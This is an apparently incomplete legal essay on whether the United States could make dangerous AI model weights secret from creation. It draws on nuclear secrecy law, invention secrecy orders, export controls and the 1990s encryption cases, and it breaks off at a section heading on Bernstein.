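# Could the United States Make AI Model Weights Secret from Creation? Nuclear Secrecy, Encryption Exports and the First Amendment

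## Model weights, secrecy law and free speech law

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture, which is the design of the calculation that uses them, can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others let anyone download them, and these models are called open-weight models. It is legally unsettled whether the United States government could forbid such publication, or go further and treat a dangerous model's weights as secret from the moment training produces them. American law has one precedent for secrecy from creation, the statute on nuclear weapons information. Court decisions from the 1990s about encryption software are also relevant, because judges treated source code as speech under the First Amendment.

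Governments have considered banning narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but none came close to banning open-source software in general. In the 2026 law review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma contrast that record with recent AI proposals, some of which would in practice prevent the open release of certain frontier models (the most capable of their day). Their example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They read the bill as imposing monitoring and other duties after release that developers could not carry out once they had published the weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider stronger measures, including a government approval process for releasing models and a classification scheme for AI research that borrows from nuclear law.

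### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them automatically over a vast number of examples until the model's answers come out as the developer wants, so no person chooses the individual values.

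A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection running at one gigabit per second can transfer it in about nineteen minutes. Users can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per weight, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which still fits on a pocket-sized drive.

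Nobel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of source code: training code, which sets out how a model learns from its data, and inference code, which defines the architecture and so how the model processes an input. People write both, and other people can read them, follow the reasoning and suggest changes, whereas a weights file contains column after column of decimals. They compare source code to a building's blueprint and weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. The comparison perhaps understates the importance of the weights, because someone who has the code without them can't run the trained model and must pay to train it again.

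A model's weights are also distinct from its outputs, which are the text, images or programs it produces when somebody uses it. A law against generating instructions for a nerve agent concerns outputs, while a law against uploading the 140-gigabyte file concerns weights, whatever anyone later does with them. Courts may well treat the two differently. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect outputs as the amplified speech of the human user, but not to protect weights. Others dispute that weights would go unprotected, partly because they make the outputs possible.

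The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users send requests through a website or programming interface, so it can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. A developer that publishes the weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate use, according to a 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to remove. Users can also cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, then distribute the altered version.

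NTIA did leave some room for enforcement, since very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can be served with legal demands. But in most areas the law lets people act and deals with the harm afterward, through damages or prosecution, and neither can bring back a file that thousands of people have copied. A government that fears a model will therefore want to act before its release, when American free speech law restricts the government most.

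### Three legal regimes that sound like one

The term "born-secret technical data" combines at least two legal categories, and people who use it often have a third in mind.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data, the nuclear secrecy category, as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has released. The Department of Energy interprets the Act as making such data secret as soon as it exists, whoever creates it, according to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995).

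"Technical data" is a term in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. According to the *Technical data* section of the eCFR, the online federal code, the term covers information required to design, make, operate or repair defense articles, along with software directly related to them. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

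In the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. The regulations cover many civilian goods with military uses and exclude most information that is already public.

Only Restricted Data is born secret. Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The National Research Council noted that Restricted Data requires no such decision, or any other government involvement, so a private physicist working alone could create it. The two export regimes govern only the passing of information to foreign countries and foreign persons. An American company may hold controlled information, use it and discuss it with other Americans without a license. A rule that made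 weights born secret would therefore go well beyond export control, and it would have few precedents. Quist, in the 2002 history *Security Classification of Information*, counted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

### Speech, conduct and content

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech," but courts have never read it to forbid every law that affects speech. They sort such laws into categories, and a law's category largely determines how much the government must prove to defend it.

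The First Amendment analysis begins with the difference between speech and conduct. A law that regulates only conduct, such as a limit on factory emissions, raises no free speech issue, and courts uphold it if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. This test is called rational-basis review, and the government nearly always passes it. If publishing weights is conduct, like shipping a machine, a ban would have to pass only this test.

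However, calling something conduct does not settle whether the First Amendment protects it. The latest major ruling on this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state argued that it was regulating a medical treatment, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–1, because the counselor who sued only talked with her clients. Even a law that mostly governs conduct needs close review when, in the case at hand, it restricts what someone communicates. The Court recognized two situations in which a burden on speech is merely incidental: when the speech is closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, and when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content.

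*Chiles* would give limited help to a developer who publishes weights. It stops the government from winning by relabeling speech as a product, but the case involved spoken words, which everyone could see were speech. A file of numbers is not obviously speech, so the developer would first have to persuade a court that publishing it communicates something.

If the developer manages that, the court then asks whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what is said, or content-neutral. Mark and Scher give the example of public service announcements: a ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based, while a ban on televising any of them after ten at night is content-neutral. This distinction is awkward to apply to weights. A rule against publishing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power looks neutral. A rule against publishing models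 that can produce instructions for culturing a pathogen could be described as depending on the content of the model's output or on the model's capabilities, and lawyers will dispute which description is right. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI would probably contain both kinds of rule, since evaluators test language models by reading the text they produce.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

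Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. A rule fails if it restricts a good deal of harmless speech. It can also fail if it covers too little, because large gaps suggest that the stated danger was not the real motive. Governments usually lose, but not always. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding review to a ban on material support for terrorist groups, as it applied to a charity that wanted to teach two such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the ban without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher emphasize that point because the harm from a published model would also lie in the future and depend on other people's choices.

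Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral rules and to laws that burden expression only incidentally. Its classic form comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a statute against destroying draft cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and set out a test with four parts:

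- the rule lies within the government's constitutional power;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- the incidental burden on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

Later decisions softened the last requirement. The government need not choose the least restrictive rule, as long as its rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The bar for an "important" interest is also fairly low. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation, as Mark and Scher point out, so preventing mass-casualty weapons would easily qualify. The main dispute would be over the third part. The government would argue that it objects to what the weights enable a computer to do, just as it objected to the destruction of O'Brien's draft card and not to his opinion of the war. The developer would answer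 that a model is dangerous because of the information it conveys.

### Stopping publication in advance

A separate body of law covers prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens, whereas ordinary criminal laws punish it afterward. Hostility to prior restraints is older than the Constitution. Until 1695, nobody in England could lawfully print anything without approval from state or church authorities, and Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* describes the struggle for a free press as one for the right to publish without that license.

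The founding American case on prior restraint is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, which had attacked local officials in the autumn of 1927. Defying the court's order carried a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes accepted that the government may restrain publication in exceptional cases, such as to keep the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers secret in wartime. Since *Near*, courts have presumed prior restraints unconstitutional and placed a heavy burden on the government to justify them.

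Model weights are very different from Hughes's examples, which are easy cases for prior restraint. Publishing a troopship's sailing date gives an enemy one fact, with one obvious use, for a few days. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, most of them harmless, and its dangers depend on what strangers do with it over years. A court considering a prior restraint also wants proof of danger before publication, but NTIA warned that proof of a model's risks might emerge only after its release. In one respect the case for restraint is stronger for weights, because a troopship can change its route once the secret is out and nothing comparable is possible with weights.

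The Supreme Court requires procedural protections when a prior restraint takes the form of a license. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve every film before a theater could show it. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* explains that the scheme failed because it gave exhibitors no timely and impartial review of the board's decisions. The Court required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film lacks protection, instead of waiting for the exhibitor to sue. Any hold before the judge rules must be brief and of fixed length, and the judge must rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards for officials, so that a license does not depend on their whim.

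In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in city parks did not have to follow the *Freedman* procedures, though it still needed adequate standards. If a court regarded a rule on model weights as content-neutral, the rule would therefore face both less demanding scrutiny and fewer procedural requirements.

Mark and Scher believe that an approval system for AI could meet the *Freedman* requirements, since it would use published criteria and end in a reviewable decision. That seems right in principle, though the timing would be tight. A film board can watch a film in an evening, while evaluators may need weeks with a new model and still disagree about what it can do. Born secrecy is harder to reconcile with *Freedman* because the restriction takes effect with no official decision, deadline or court hearing beforehand. The developer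 must stay silent until the government chooses to release the information.

### Dividing the question

Asking whether the United States could make weights secret from creation means asking three things, and the answers need not agree.

Whether an existing statute covers model weights depends on how broadly the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws can be read. Officials who read them broadly would meet resistance even without a free speech challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to invoke the major questions doctrine, under which judges decline to find powers of great economic or political importance in statutes that do not clearly grant them.

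Congress has already written a statute that makes nuclear information secret from creation, so the general form of such a law exists. The difficulty is defining which model weights a similar statute would cover. A threshold based on computing power is simple to apply and easier to defend as content-neutral, but it will include harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A definition based on dangerous abilities matches the risk more closely but is more likely to face strict scrutiny.

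It is unclear whether either kind of law would survive in court, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A judge facing the first case about weights would have to choose among lower-court decisions on code, the nuclear precedent and the general tests above. That choice could decide the case, since a ban that a court would easily uphold as a regulation of conduct could be struck down as a prior restraint on speech, even if the model and the evidence of danger were the same.

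## The case for making dangerous weights secret from creation

The first argument from the nuclear precedent is that officials can decide whether information is too dangerous to publish only if they see it before everybody else does. Government lawyers made this argument in 1979, when they sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that Congress had made atomic information secret at birth so that nobody would divulge it before the United States could assess its importance. Their brief appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. The argument is, if anything, stronger for weights, because a developer who may publish until somebody objects can do so before any official has tested the model, and nobody can take the file back afterward.

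Some people persuaded by this argument think the Atomic Energy Act already covers certain weights. Others want Congress to pass a new law modeled on it. Both positions depend in large part on how the Act works.

### How the Atomic Energy Act works

The Act began as a much more open bill. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 made the free flow of basic science its main principle and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only related technical know-how. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee also doubted that the Espionage Act protected technical information well enough. By April it had given up trying to separate science from technique, renamed a section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information," and invented the category of Restricted Data. Everything about the wartime bomb project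 was already secret, and the new definition kept it secret until the Commission chose to release it. According to the House Committee, the Commission then treated atomic information as born classified, though it never used the phrase.

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly to let private companies build reactors. It left the secrecy provisions largely alone, but added the "design" of weapons to the definition and relaxed the test for release. Under the U.S. Code, officials may now declassify data that can be released "without undue risk to the common defense and security." The definition, as reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), still opens with "all data concerning." It classifies information only by subject, with no exception for publicly available facts.

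Separate criminal provisions enforce the definition. The main one is section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*. It applies to anyone who has a document, plan, model, appliance or other information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and communicates, transmits or discloses it to any person. The prosecution must also prove one of two states of mind. If the defendant intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, the maximum penalty is life in prison and a $100,000 fine. If the defendant only had "reason to believe" the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years and $50,000.

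People with government ties face a stricter rule. Under *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, another section of the U.S. Code, a current or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee commits an offense by knowingly passing the data to someone not authorized to receive it, if they knew or had reason to believe that it was Restricted Data. Prosecutors need not show that the person expected harm, which is the central question when the accused is an outsider, such as an AI company with no nuclear contracts.

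The Act does not forbid having the data. Acquiring it is a crime only if the person intends to injure the country or help a foreign one. Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that no law punished mere possession, and the House Committee concluded that the government could not require private citizens to submit their work for clearance. A physicist could therefore write down a bomb design at home, hold Restricted Data from that moment, and break no law until she showed it to somebody.

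Under Section 2280 of the U.S. Code, when the responsible agency judges that a person "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop it. The court may grant a temporary or permanent injunction once the agency shows that the violation is about to happen. For anyone worried about model weights, this is the most useful part of the statute because it can prevent an upload rather than punish it afterward.

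### Has it ever reached private work?

Officials have claimed for nearly eighty years that the Act covers information from private laboratories, though their own lawyers were unsure for much of that time. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private work, but he admitted that laymen might doubt it. He suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to the Act, but Congress did not add them.

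The question became practical in 1960, when several American companies became interested in gas centrifuges, machines that could enrich uranium in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission's staff drafted a regulation for privately generated Restricted Data. In 1965 a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data at all. After a year of discussion, the department agreed to a version that did not mention criminal penalties. Industry and the New York City Bar Association still objected, and the Commission never issued the rule. When KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, approached the Commission in 1969 about its private work on laser fusion, the Commission resorted to contracts that bound the company to secrecy and paid it nothing.

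The government did classify some private inventions. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, was the only such case, but later printed a correction. The director of the Energy Department's classification office remembered at least one more, a technology similar to AVLIS, another laser enrichment method. A former director recalled that officials had considered some of KMS's fusion work classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Commission also published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report once a process had been shown to work, so that the Commission could advise on classification.

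Precedents exist, but they are few, and all of them concern enrichment or fusion. A company in those fields usually needs the government as a customer, licensor or supplier, so it has good reason to cooperate. A company that gives away a language model may need nothing from the Energy Department.

The department's current rules also complicate the phrase "born secret." *Can information generated by private entities*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, confirms that the department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), the earlier version, required the same personal decision. The statute does not. A private developer would surely argue that nothing it made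 was restricted until the Secretary signed, while the government would answer that a department cannot narrow by regulation what Congress defined by subject. If the developer is right, private information in practice becomes secret only when one of these officials classifies it, though the official needs no connection to the work and no consent from its owner.

The best-known private case is the hardest to confirm. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show how easily it could be done. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, say that the government classified his work and made distributing it illegal under the Act. The two classification directors did not include Phillips in the examples they gave Secrecy News, though they were speaking from memory. The newsletter also noted that disputes with individual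 authors had concerned information the government had already generated and classified, whereas SILEX was new. If officials did restrict Phillips's paper, they were probably treating it as a reproduction of information that was already secret. That would make it a closer parallel for AI than the laser cases, because the immediate worry about language models is that they will reconstruct weapons knowledge the government already has.

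### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 silences private inventors in a different way. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security," the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the agency did not pay for the work and owns no part of it. Officials on the military's patent board called inventors from outside the defense world "John Does."

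About 3,500 of these orders were in force in 1980, the oldest from 1942. The Energy Department had renewed 1,117 the previous year, including 76 on privately owned applications. One order, in April 1978, went to George Davida, a professor working on cryptography. The House Committee blamed it on subordinates who had made a decision the law reserved for the agency head. Cryptography patents have drawn hundreds of these orders over the decades, according to notes to *Restricted Research*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It.

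Supporters of secret weights can point to how little resistance the system met. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or whether the Act complied with the First Amendment. Inventors can claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. The committee drew the opposite conclusion and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real." The absence of a ruling also doesn't mean that a court would approve, since it may mean only that few inventors could afford to sue.

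The Invention Secrecy Act has two weaknesses as a template for controlling weights. An official has to issue an order, so nothing is secret from creation, and an inventor can avoid the system by not applying for a patent. AI developers who give their weights away don't need a patent. Atomic energy law addresses the second weakness in its own field by requiring anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to either apply for a patent or describe the invention to the Energy Department within six months. Congress could impose a similar duty on companies that train large models. Without one, it's hard to see how officials would learn of a dangerous model in time.

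### Might some weights already be restricted?

Zhang, a graduate student at Princeton, and Henderson, a computer scientist there with legal training, think the existing Act may already apply. They argue that if a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, its output may well communicate Restricted Data. Assembling the answer from public sources would be no defense. In *The Progressive*'s case, the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together, and the trial judge blocked the article.

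Zhang and Henderson then extend the argument from a model's outputs to its weights. If nuclear information is embedded in the weights so that the public can retrieve it, the model may be born secret from the moment training encoded the information, or perhaps only the weights attributable to that information would be. If a developer can reliably stop the model from revealing the information, the restrictions might cover only its outputs and not the model itself. Zhang and Henderson therefore treat open and closed models differently, because the operator of a closed model can keep a filter between the weights and the user, while people who download an open model can remove it.

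The conclusion about open models is plausible, but the reasoning about closed ones fits the statute badly. Restricted Data is defined by subject matter, so if the open file incorporates a bomb design, an identical file on a private server does too, even if the company's website filters what users can get from it. It would be better to distinguish the two cases by the offense, since the company with the closed model only possesses the data, which is legal, while the company that uploads the file discloses it. The practical result is nearly the same, except that the closed developer would hold Restricted Data and would need to be careful about who else received a copy.

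Zhang and Henderson also think the mental element would be easier to prove than it sounds. In their reading, the judge in *The Progressive*'s case more or less inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article. A prosecutor could also quote an AI company's own statements to show that it knew what its product might do. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the point at which models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This gives developers an incentive not to investigate the danger or discuss it openly, because doing so would make them easier to convict.

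### One model under the statute

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-weight model on public text and announces that it will release the weights on Friday. Government scientists test the model on Monday and find that a patient user can get it to correctly explain a feature of thermonuclear weapon design that the government has never released.

The explanation easily fits the definition because it is data concerning the design of an atomic weapon. The weights file is a less obvious fit, but section 2274 covers anything "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, so prosecutors need only show that the file contains the design, not that it consists of Restricted Data. The statute's list includes the word "model," but in 1954 that presumably meant a physical mock-up, and a court would be unwise to rely much on it.

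Publishing the weights also seems to count as disclosure, though the company could argue that it is publishing only decimals and that nobody learns anything about bombs until a user runs the file and asks the right questions. Someone who mails a blueprint in cipher with the key enclosed has transmitted the blueprint, even though the recipient must decipher it. Running an open model takes more equipment than deciphering a letter, but the company publishes the weights so that people will run them.

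The hardest element to prove is the company's state of mind. The life sentence is ruled out because the company wants customers and prestige and doesn't intend to injure anyone. Prosecutors would have to show it had reason to believe that the design "will be utilized" to injure the country or to give an advantage to "any foreign nation." The company would stress the word "will." It would argue that somebody among millions of downloaders might misuse the design, but that it can't name anyone who will, and that a bomb needs material no download supplies. The government would stress "any foreign nation." The text does not require the nation to be hostile or the advantage to be a finished weapon, and a foreign government that saved a year of research would arguably have gained an advantage. If the scientists had already given the company their findings, the company could hardly deny that it had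 been warned.

The remaining requirement is the Secretary's signature on a written decision, under the rule on privately generated information. The government might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the model only reproduced a design that federal laboratories had classified long ago, but a cautious department would get the decision anyway. The Attorney General could then ask a court on Wednesday or Thursday for an injunction under section 2280. The government would have a respectable case under the text of the Act, though whether the First Amendment would allow a judge to grant the injunction is a separate question.

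Without the tests, nobody would have asked the model about thermonuclear design, and the company would release it in good faith. If Zhang and Henderson are right, the file would still have incorporated Restricted Data from the day training ended. But the company would probably have committed no crime, because it had no reason to believe that the data was there. The people who downloaded the file would have committed none either, unless they meant to do harm. If officials discovered the problem a month later, they could warn the hosting sites, which would then have reason to believe that the file contained the data, but they could not demand that thousands of private owners delete their copies on the ground that possession is illegal.

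Born secrecy can therefore apply to weights at creation, but it has little effect until somebody tests the model and tells the developer. Zhang and Henderson seem to recognize this, since most of their recommendations concern testing. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear questions, and to set up a clear process for smaller developers who lack the large laboratories' informal contacts in Washington. They note that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's outputs. But officials would first have to suspect the model, and the Act doesn't require developers to come forward with one that nobody suspects.

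### Bombs only, and which numbers?

The most obvious objection is that the Act covers only nuclear subjects. The U.S. Code (2023) defines an atomic weapon as a device "utilizing atomic energy," and atomic energy as energy released by nuclear fission or nuclear transformation. A model that can design a pathogen or break into a power company's network falls outside that definition. Much of the worry about published weights concerns those abilities, which no reading of "all data concerning" could cover.

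The government could use the Act to block a general-purpose model because of a single nuclear secret, but this would work only once or twice. Such a model comes as a single file, so if it contains a restricted weapon design, an injunction against publishing the file also keeps its biological and cyber abilities off the market. Developers would respond by filtering nuclear physics out of the training data, or by retraining the model until it could no longer answer questions about weapon design. They could then release it with its dangerous biological and cyber abilities intact.

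The Atomic Energy Act could even interfere with broader state laws. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Act has no clause preserving state law on nuclear information. A court might decide that Congress meant only federal law to govern that information, and strike down the nuclear part of such a law.

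The other objection is that nobody can yet reliably separate the secret part of a model from the rest. In a paper archive, a classification officer can black out a secret paragraph and release everything else. Zhang and Henderson suggest that "perhaps just those weights" linked to nuclear information are secret, which assumes that somebody could find them. But training spreads what a model learns across many weights, and each weight affects many answers. Mark and Scher, who favor classification, concede that the people who study the inside of AI models largely do not understand how the models work. The government would therefore have to restrict either the entire file or none of it, and restricting the entire file would suppress a tool for writing software and translating letters because of a few paragraphs it might produce.

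The Act's defenders can reply that "incorporating" is a broad word. If a thousand-page book contained one page of bomb design that the author could not remove, section 2274 would presumably apply to the whole book. The developer could object under the First Amendment to suppressing the rest of the file, or the Secretary could consider that harm before signing, but the harm does not show that the file falls outside the definition.

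The answer fails if the model has no such page. A model may repeat a design that appeared in its training data, or it may work the design out from ordinary physics when a user asks. In the second case, it is doubtful that the weights contain data concerning a weapon. They give the model the ability to produce such data, as Phillips did. If the government classified anything in 1976, it classified his paper. Nobody suggested that his knowledge of physics was Restricted Data or that Princeton had disclosed secrets by educating him. Zhang and Henderson list AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research as a separate problem, and say it is unclear when a synthesis of information becomes "born classified."

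This seems to be the weakest point in the claim that current law already covers weights, and it gets weaker as models improve. Zhang and Henderson measured AI against an undergraduate physics student, a level that the leading models have since passed. The better a model reasons, the less it needs to have stored, and the harder it is to say that the file contains a secret that someone could retrieve.

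### Copying the scheme for AI

Congress could avoid these problems of interpretation by writing a new statute. Mark and Scher say it would have to, because they find no existing power to classify AI research. They propose that Congress authorize particular agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, with penalties for publishing it like those for leaking other classified information. They also suggest exempting the agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures, because notice, public comment and White House review can take longer than the time between one frontier model and the next.

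Supporters' historical argument begins in 1940, before the Act, when physicists led by Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of those papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement but got it wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding that one result may have delayed the German project by years, and it took no statute or censor. Supporters say that if a few AI methods are similarly decisive, secrecy could allow more time for safety work or an international agreement.

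The same episode shows that secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through American and British journals for work on fission and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. The House Committee recounts this but draws no lesson from it. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so withholding one more might attract less notice today, but a government list of forbidden topics would attract a great deal.

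The most detailed scheme of this kind is the draft treaty article *Restricted Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Like the Atomic Energy Act, it works by subject. It would restrict research in five areas:

- better or more efficient methods for creating frontier models;
- training methods that are distributed across many sites or suited to consumer hardware;
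- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

An international agency would sort all such work into "Controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" research, which they must prevent. It could redraw both categories as the technology changed. No country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. This ban would go further than the Atomic Energy Act, which punishes disclosure but lets private physicists think and calculate freely.

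Both proposals are mainly about research rather than weights. The MIRI article doesn't list trained models among its five areas, and Mark and Scher would handle model releases through a separate approval process. A research ban would still affect open releases, because a developer who publishes weights must also publish the architecture needed to run them, and that architecture may include a restricted improvement. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and academic research but not weights. If so, secrecy from creation would be easier to defend for weights than for the research they propose to classify. Their analysis is tentative, and MIRI's page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a starting point for future work. Scher works at MIRI, so the two proposals are not independent.

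The nuclear experience also shows the risk of making a secrecy law too broad. By the 1950s the Act covered reactor technology that companies wanted to develop commercially, and Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress that outsiders dared not publish an original thought until the Commission had cleared it. Oscar Ruebhausen, a lawyer for the New York City bar, told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" except in specific categories, such as weapons, that Congress itself defined. A panel advising Congress made a similar recommendation three years later. AI resembles reactors more than bombs, since nearly all of its uses are civilian. A statute that made all frontier weights secret would restrict civilian work as the Act did, but on a much larger scale.

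His narrower approach is the most defensible form of the proposal. Congress would name a few dangerous abilities, such as substantial help in building a nuclear or biological weapon, and make secret only the weights of models that have them. But unlike a physicist writing about bomb design, a developer can't tell by looking at the weights whether they fall into a forbidden category. Somebody would have to test every powerful model before release, and the developer would have to wait for the result. The rule would then operate much like a license to publish, and a court would probably treat it as one.

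## The case that publishing weights is protected speech

For most of the 1990s, Americans needed a government license to post encryption source code on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Three people sued, and advocates of open AI models now rely heavily on the judges' opinions in those cases. The plaintiffs won less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, and most of what they won does not bind any court today.

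### Doubts in the 1970s

Judges and government lawyers had worried about the arms export rules long before those lawsuits. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reviewed a conviction for exporting technical data without a license. The data described a tape-wrapping method that could be used in missile parts. Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarized the decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996). The appeals judges feared that a broad reading of "technical data" could "seriously impede scientific research and publishing." They therefore limited the term to data significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of military goods, and held that the licensing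 rules, so limited, were not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

*Edler* helps both sides because it protects general research from the arms rules but lets the government require a license for information closely tied to a listed weapon.

That year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered how the arms rules applied to public cryptography, meaning work on codes by people outside the government. It concluded that the technical data provisions were "directed at communication" and so needed a stronger justification than the lenient *O'Brien* test, from the draft card case, required. Bernstein's lawyers put the office's memorandum before Patel two decades later, and she quoted it against the Justice Department.

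In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations gave public cryptography nearly sixty pages of its report on the classification of private ideas, between the chapters on secret patents and atomic energy. The committee noted that President Carter's 1978 order on national security information barred officials from classifying private research unless it drew on secrets the researcher had already been given, or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. Officials therefore largely could not classify an independent cryptographer's work, and to control it they had to use patent secrecy orders or the export rules.

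### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which has a long section of printed source code. The department replied that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, which the department classified as a defense article, in the same legal category as military cryptographic equipment. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

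In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Karn argued that his diskette was pure speech because people could read the code on a screen and the code included comments that only a human reader would use. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected everything on the diskette, but still upheld the export rule.

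Richey considered the rule content-neutral because the government wanted to keep encryption software on a disk from helping foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not to suppress any idea in the code. He therefore applied the *O'Brien* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. Karn argued that the rule accomplished nothing because the algorithms were already available abroad or so weak that the National Security Agency could break them. Richey refused to examine this argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy judgment, which courts should not second-guess. He added that without the rule, foreign targets would undoubtedly have more encryption products to choose from.

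He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that scanning or typing in the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

*Karn* is probably the encryption ruling most useful to a government that wants to stop a model's release. A judge who followed it could accept that weights are speech and that similar models are already available abroad, and still uphold a ban on publishing the weights without asking for evidence of harm. But it is a trial court's decision, and no appeals court endorsed its reasoning. The government changed the encryption rules while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997.

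### Bernstein and Snuffle

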